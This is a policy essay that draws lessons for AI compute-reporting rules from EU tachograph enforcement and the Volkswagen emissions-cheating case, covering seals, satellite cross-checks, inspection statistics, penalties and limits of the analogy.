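No AI developer has had to keep a sealed counter for a regulator, so nobody knows how such a company would treat one. But hauliers and carmakers have long had to use regulated devices that they could profit from tampering with. European law requires most heavy trucks to carry a tachograph, which records the driver's hours, and American law bars carmakers from selling a model until it passes an emissions test.

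### Seals, signatures and workshops

EU rules limit truck drivers to nine hours of driving a day (ten hours twice a week) and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A haulier that ignores these limits can make more deliveries with the same trucks and drivers.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires digital tachographs to record speed, distance, time, the driver's identity and activity, and any abnormal event that might be attempted fraud. A motion sensor at the gearbox sends signals to a unit that stores the data, and each driver inserts a personal smart card. Downloaded data is digitally signed, so an inspector can tell whether anyone has altered the file.

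Each model of tachograph needs official approval, and the maker must notify the approval authority before changing the hardware or software. A certification body tests whether someone with publicly available knowledge could exploit the device's known weaknesses. That standard is reasonable for hauliers but would be too low for AI developers that employ chip designers.

Only approved workshops and vehicle makers may install a tachograph. They seal its vulnerable connections, including the one between the sensor and the gearbox, and stamp each seal with a registered mark. If a mechanic has to break a seal to repair the truck, the truck must carry a written statement of the time and reason, and an approved workshop must recalibrate the tachograph and replace the seal within seven days. A week without a seal is tolerable for a truck, but a large cluster of Rubin chips could finish a reportable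 training run in that time.

At least every two years, a workshop inspects the seals, looks for manipulation devices or traces of them, and measures the tyres. The tachograph calculates distance from wheel rotations, so it needs the correct tyre circumference. If the tyres are 3.3 metres around but the tachograph is set to 3.0 metres, it understates speed and distance by 9%, even if every seal is intact. An operation counter has a similar setting, the number of operations it adds for each instruction, which inspectors would also need to check.

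Workshops depend on hauliers for business, so they might be tempted to overlook a problem. Governments therefore audit each workshop's procedures every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits on at least 10% of workshops each year. The smart cards that let workshop staff calibrate tachographs expire within a year.

Between inspections, officers stop trucks at the roadside and read their tachograph data. They can send a suspicious truck to a workshop for tests and keep any manipulation device as evidence. The regulation prohibits having such a device on the truck, so an officer who finds one does not have to prove which hours the driver falsified. A compute-reporting law could similarly ban tools for altering counter readings.

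Each EU country sets its own penalties, and companies are generally liable for their drivers' offences. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/403*, serious infringements can also cause a haulier to lose the "good repute" it needs to stay in business.

### Why the EU added satellite positioning

A well-known way to cheat is to hold a magnet against the motion sensor, which makes the tachograph record rest while the truck is moving. The digital signature remains valid because the false reading enters before the tachograph signs the data. An operation counter would have the same weakness if the developer could interfere with the signal between the arithmetic circuits and the counter.

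According to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), one aim of the 2014 regulation was to make tachograph fraud harder. The regulation introduced a "smart" tachograph, which became mandatory in new trucks in June 2019, followed by a second version in August 2023. The device records the truck's satellite position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. It can also check the motion sensor against the satellite signal, and it records a conflict if the sensor indicates that the truck is parked while its position keeps changing.

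As a truck drives past, officers can read warning data from its smart tachograph, including the latest attempted security breach, the longest power cut and any motion conflict. The regulation does not allow automatic fines based on this data, so an officer has to stop the truck and check it first. Officers must delete the data within three hours unless it points to manipulation. A regulator could treat daily reports from AI chips the same way, so that a missing report or one that didn't match the power records led to a visit but not directly to a penalty.

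Satellite positioning does not help with every false record. The tachograph detects driving automatically, but the driver selects whether other time is recorded as work, availability or rest. National authorities found that drivers often record unloading as rest, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Operation counters have the same limitation when a developer labels training as inference.

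### What inspectors find

In 2021 and 2022, inspectors checked 4.7% of drivers' working days and found about three million offences of all kinds. The table compares these two years with the previous two, using the Commission's figures. The number of manipulation and misuse offences is an estimate from the rounded percentages.

| | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles checked at the roadside | 4.11 million | 3.56 million |
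| Offences found at the roadside | 1.36 million | 1.53 million |
| Share involving manipulation or misuse of the tachograph | 4% | 6% |
| Estimated manipulation and misuse offences | 54,000 | 92,000 |
| Offences found at company premises | 0.89 million | 1.50 million |
| Officers trained to analyse digital tachographs | 20,058 | 17,081 |

In the later period, officers found roughly one case of manipulation or misuse for every 39 vehicles they stopped, about twice the earlier rate. The Commission gives no separate figure for physical tampering, and "misuse" also covers simpler offences, such as driving with a colleague's card.

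These figures don't reliably show how many hauliers cheat, because officers tend to stop suspicious trucks and may miss well-hidden devices. The national figures are even less reliable. In Malta, manipulation and misuse made up 39% of roadside offences, but officers checked only 22 vehicles. In Slovenia, the number of roadside offences per 100 working days checked rose from 2.7 to 44.7 between the two periods, probably because officers changed how they checked or counted rather than because people drove differently.

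The figures show that tampering and misuse continue despite seals, signatures and approved workshops. Only 2% of the vehicles checked had a smart tachograph, which is too few to show whether its satellite positioning has helped.

Checks at company premises find 3.8 offences per 100 working days, compared with 2.1 for roadside checks. The Netherlands increased the share of working days it checked at premises from 14% to 69%, and its overall detection rate rose from 2.7 to 11.8 offences per 100 days. At an office, inspectors can compare tachograph data with fuel receipts, delivery notes and wages. They could probably compare counter readings with a developer's job records in the same way.

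All of this takes staff and equipment. The number of trained officers fell by 15% between the two periods, and the number of devices for reading tachographs fell from about 13,000 to 8,300. Six countries missed the legal minimum of checking 3% of working days. Without enough inspectors, a broken seal might go unnoticed until the next workshop visit, up to two years later. Governments can make better use of their staff by targeting checks, and the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) describes a common formula for rating each haulier's risk from its past offences.

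### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen wrote the software that controlled its cars' emissions, whereas a haulier does not write its tachograph's software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* and described what it did in an attached statement of facts.

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It must submit results from a standard test, in which the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. It must also describe any feature that changes how the emissions controls work.

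In 2006, Volkswagen supervisors realised that the company could not design a diesel engine that met strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the published test pattern. The software kept the emissions controls working well enough for the cars to pass the test but made the controls much less effective on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

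Volkswagen's applications included a signed statement that the cars complied "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", though senior engineers at the company knew the statement was false. The American compute survey would have relied on similar wording.

Volkswagen later improved the deception. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. The engineers made the software check the steering wheel's angle, because nobody turns the wheel during a laboratory test. The company installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

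A rule requiring companies to declare software changes would not have exposed this update, because Volkswagen gave a false explanation for it. A regulator that approves firmware for AI chips should therefore test each new version itself, using calculations that the firmware cannot recognise as tests.

The risk depends on who writes the software and who benefits from a false reading.

| Device | Who writes its software? | Who gains from a false reading? | Possible second measurement |
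|---|---|---|---|
| Tachograph | Tachograph maker | Haulier | Satellite position |
| Volkswagen's emissions controls | Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Emissions on the road |
| Counter on a chip the developer buys | Chip maker | Developer | Power and network records |
| Counter on a chip the developer designs | Developer | Developer | Power and network records |

A developer that buys NVIDIA chips is like a haulier, while Google, which designs its own TPUs, is closer to Volkswagen. Official approval of a TPU counter would provide little assurance if Google controlled both the firmware and the test conditions.

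### How the fraud came to light

Researchers at West Virginia University measured the on-road emissions of three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the laboratory. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014, almost eight years after the conspiracy began.

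The road test succeeded because it measured the same emissions under conditions that Volkswagen did not control, and because the difference was enormous. A developer that reported a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as 9 × 10^25 would be understating it by 25%, and power records could easily fail to reveal a gap that small. A second measurement is much more likely to expose a large undeclared run than to settle a dispute over a total near the threshold.

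After the results came out, Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year, the company's employees gave regulators false technical explanations and offered repairs that would not solve the problem. California's Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, ran its own tests and asked increasingly detailed questions.

The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee told California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests, although the script supervisors had approved for the meeting still concealed this. The company formally admitted using the software two weeks later, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

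The power to withhold a certificate was useful because regulators could use it without first proving fraud. An AI licensing agency could similarly refuse a developer's next licence until the developer explained a discrepancy. This would not require a mechanism in the chips to stop a run, but the agency would have to verify the explanation. In January 2015, California said it would not approve the 2016 models with Volkswagen's larger engine until Audi, the subsidiary that developed the engine, confirmed that those models did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave a misleading presentation on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day.

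Volkswagen's engineers had known about the software for years. Some raised objections with their supervisors in 2006, and others raised concerns with theirs in 2013 about the steering-wheel check, but the statement of facts mentions no employee who told American regulators before August 2015. When the company was about to order staff to preserve documents, some employees deleted them. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files, but an AI regulator would be safer with its own copy of signed chip records.

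### What Volkswagen paid

The scheme lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015 and involved about 585,000 cars sold in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. According to the plea agreement, its settlements with car owners and payments to a pollution fund were worth another $11 billion. The total was $15.3 billion, or about $26,000 per car. Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017) reports that the cost would have bankrupted many companies, but Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash. Prosecutors had charged seven employees by then.

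In 2006, nobody at Volkswagen could have known the final bill, but large fines were already possible. Even a manager who knew the final bill would have expected the scheme to cost $153 million, or about $260 per car, if he thought the chance of detection was 1%. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor approved the software and in effect told those present not to get caught, apparently because he thought the company could avoid detection.

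In April 2014, after the road test, employees gave another supervisor an estimate of the fines Volkswagen might face for each car. The company had already sold most of the cars by then, so the prospect of a large penalty gave it a reason to keep hiding the fraud. Regulators can weaken this incentive by offering much lower fines to companies that come forward before an investigation. Volkswagen did not come forward voluntarily, yet it still received a discount of about 20% from the bottom of the recommended range for cooperating later. An AI law should probably make the difference in fines between early disclosure and late cooperation much larger.

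The Volkswagen case shows that a multibillion-dollar penalty cannot replace inspections when managers expect to escape detection. We cannot tell from one company's case how many other carmakers obeyed the law because they feared a large fine.

### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

EU inspectors visited 84,128 haulage companies in 2021 and 2022, while the Bureau of Industry and Security expected its AI reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. With so few developers, a regulator could examine each one far more closely than any haulier. But it would also find few cases of cheating, so it would have little evidence about which inspection methods worked. The threat of losing a licence is also less credible for a large developer than for a small haulage firm.

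One tachograph can show that a driver worked too long, but a regulator has to combine readings from thousands of chips to show that a training run passed 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors need only a much smaller sample, however. Checking 4.7% of a fleet of 100,000 chips would mean inspecting 4,700, while Shavit's method required only about five a month in the H100 example.

Outsiders can see a truck on the road, and researchers could test Volkswagen's diesels without the company's permission. Nobody outside an AI developer can watch what its data centre is training, so independent measurement would require a legal right of access, or instruments on the power supply and network. Developers would also have stronger reasons to resist it, because the secrets involved are more valuable than a haulier's routes.

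AI training differs most from these cases in how much harm a single violation could cause. Each tachograph offence adds a little to the risk of an accident, and pollution from Volkswagen's cars built up over years. But one undeclared training run could produce a dangerous model that someone steals or misuses before the regulator learns of it. Volkswagen's employees learned of the road test seventeen months before one of them told regulators the truth. In that time, 40,000 Rubin chips could complete more than 100 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

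Truck inspectors can also rely on repeat offences. If they checked 4.7% of working days at random, and a driver broke the rules one day a week, they would have a 92% chance of checking at least one of those days within a year. For a driver who broke the rules only once, the chance would be 4.7%. An AI developer might need only one illegal run, so its regulator cannot count on catching it the next time.
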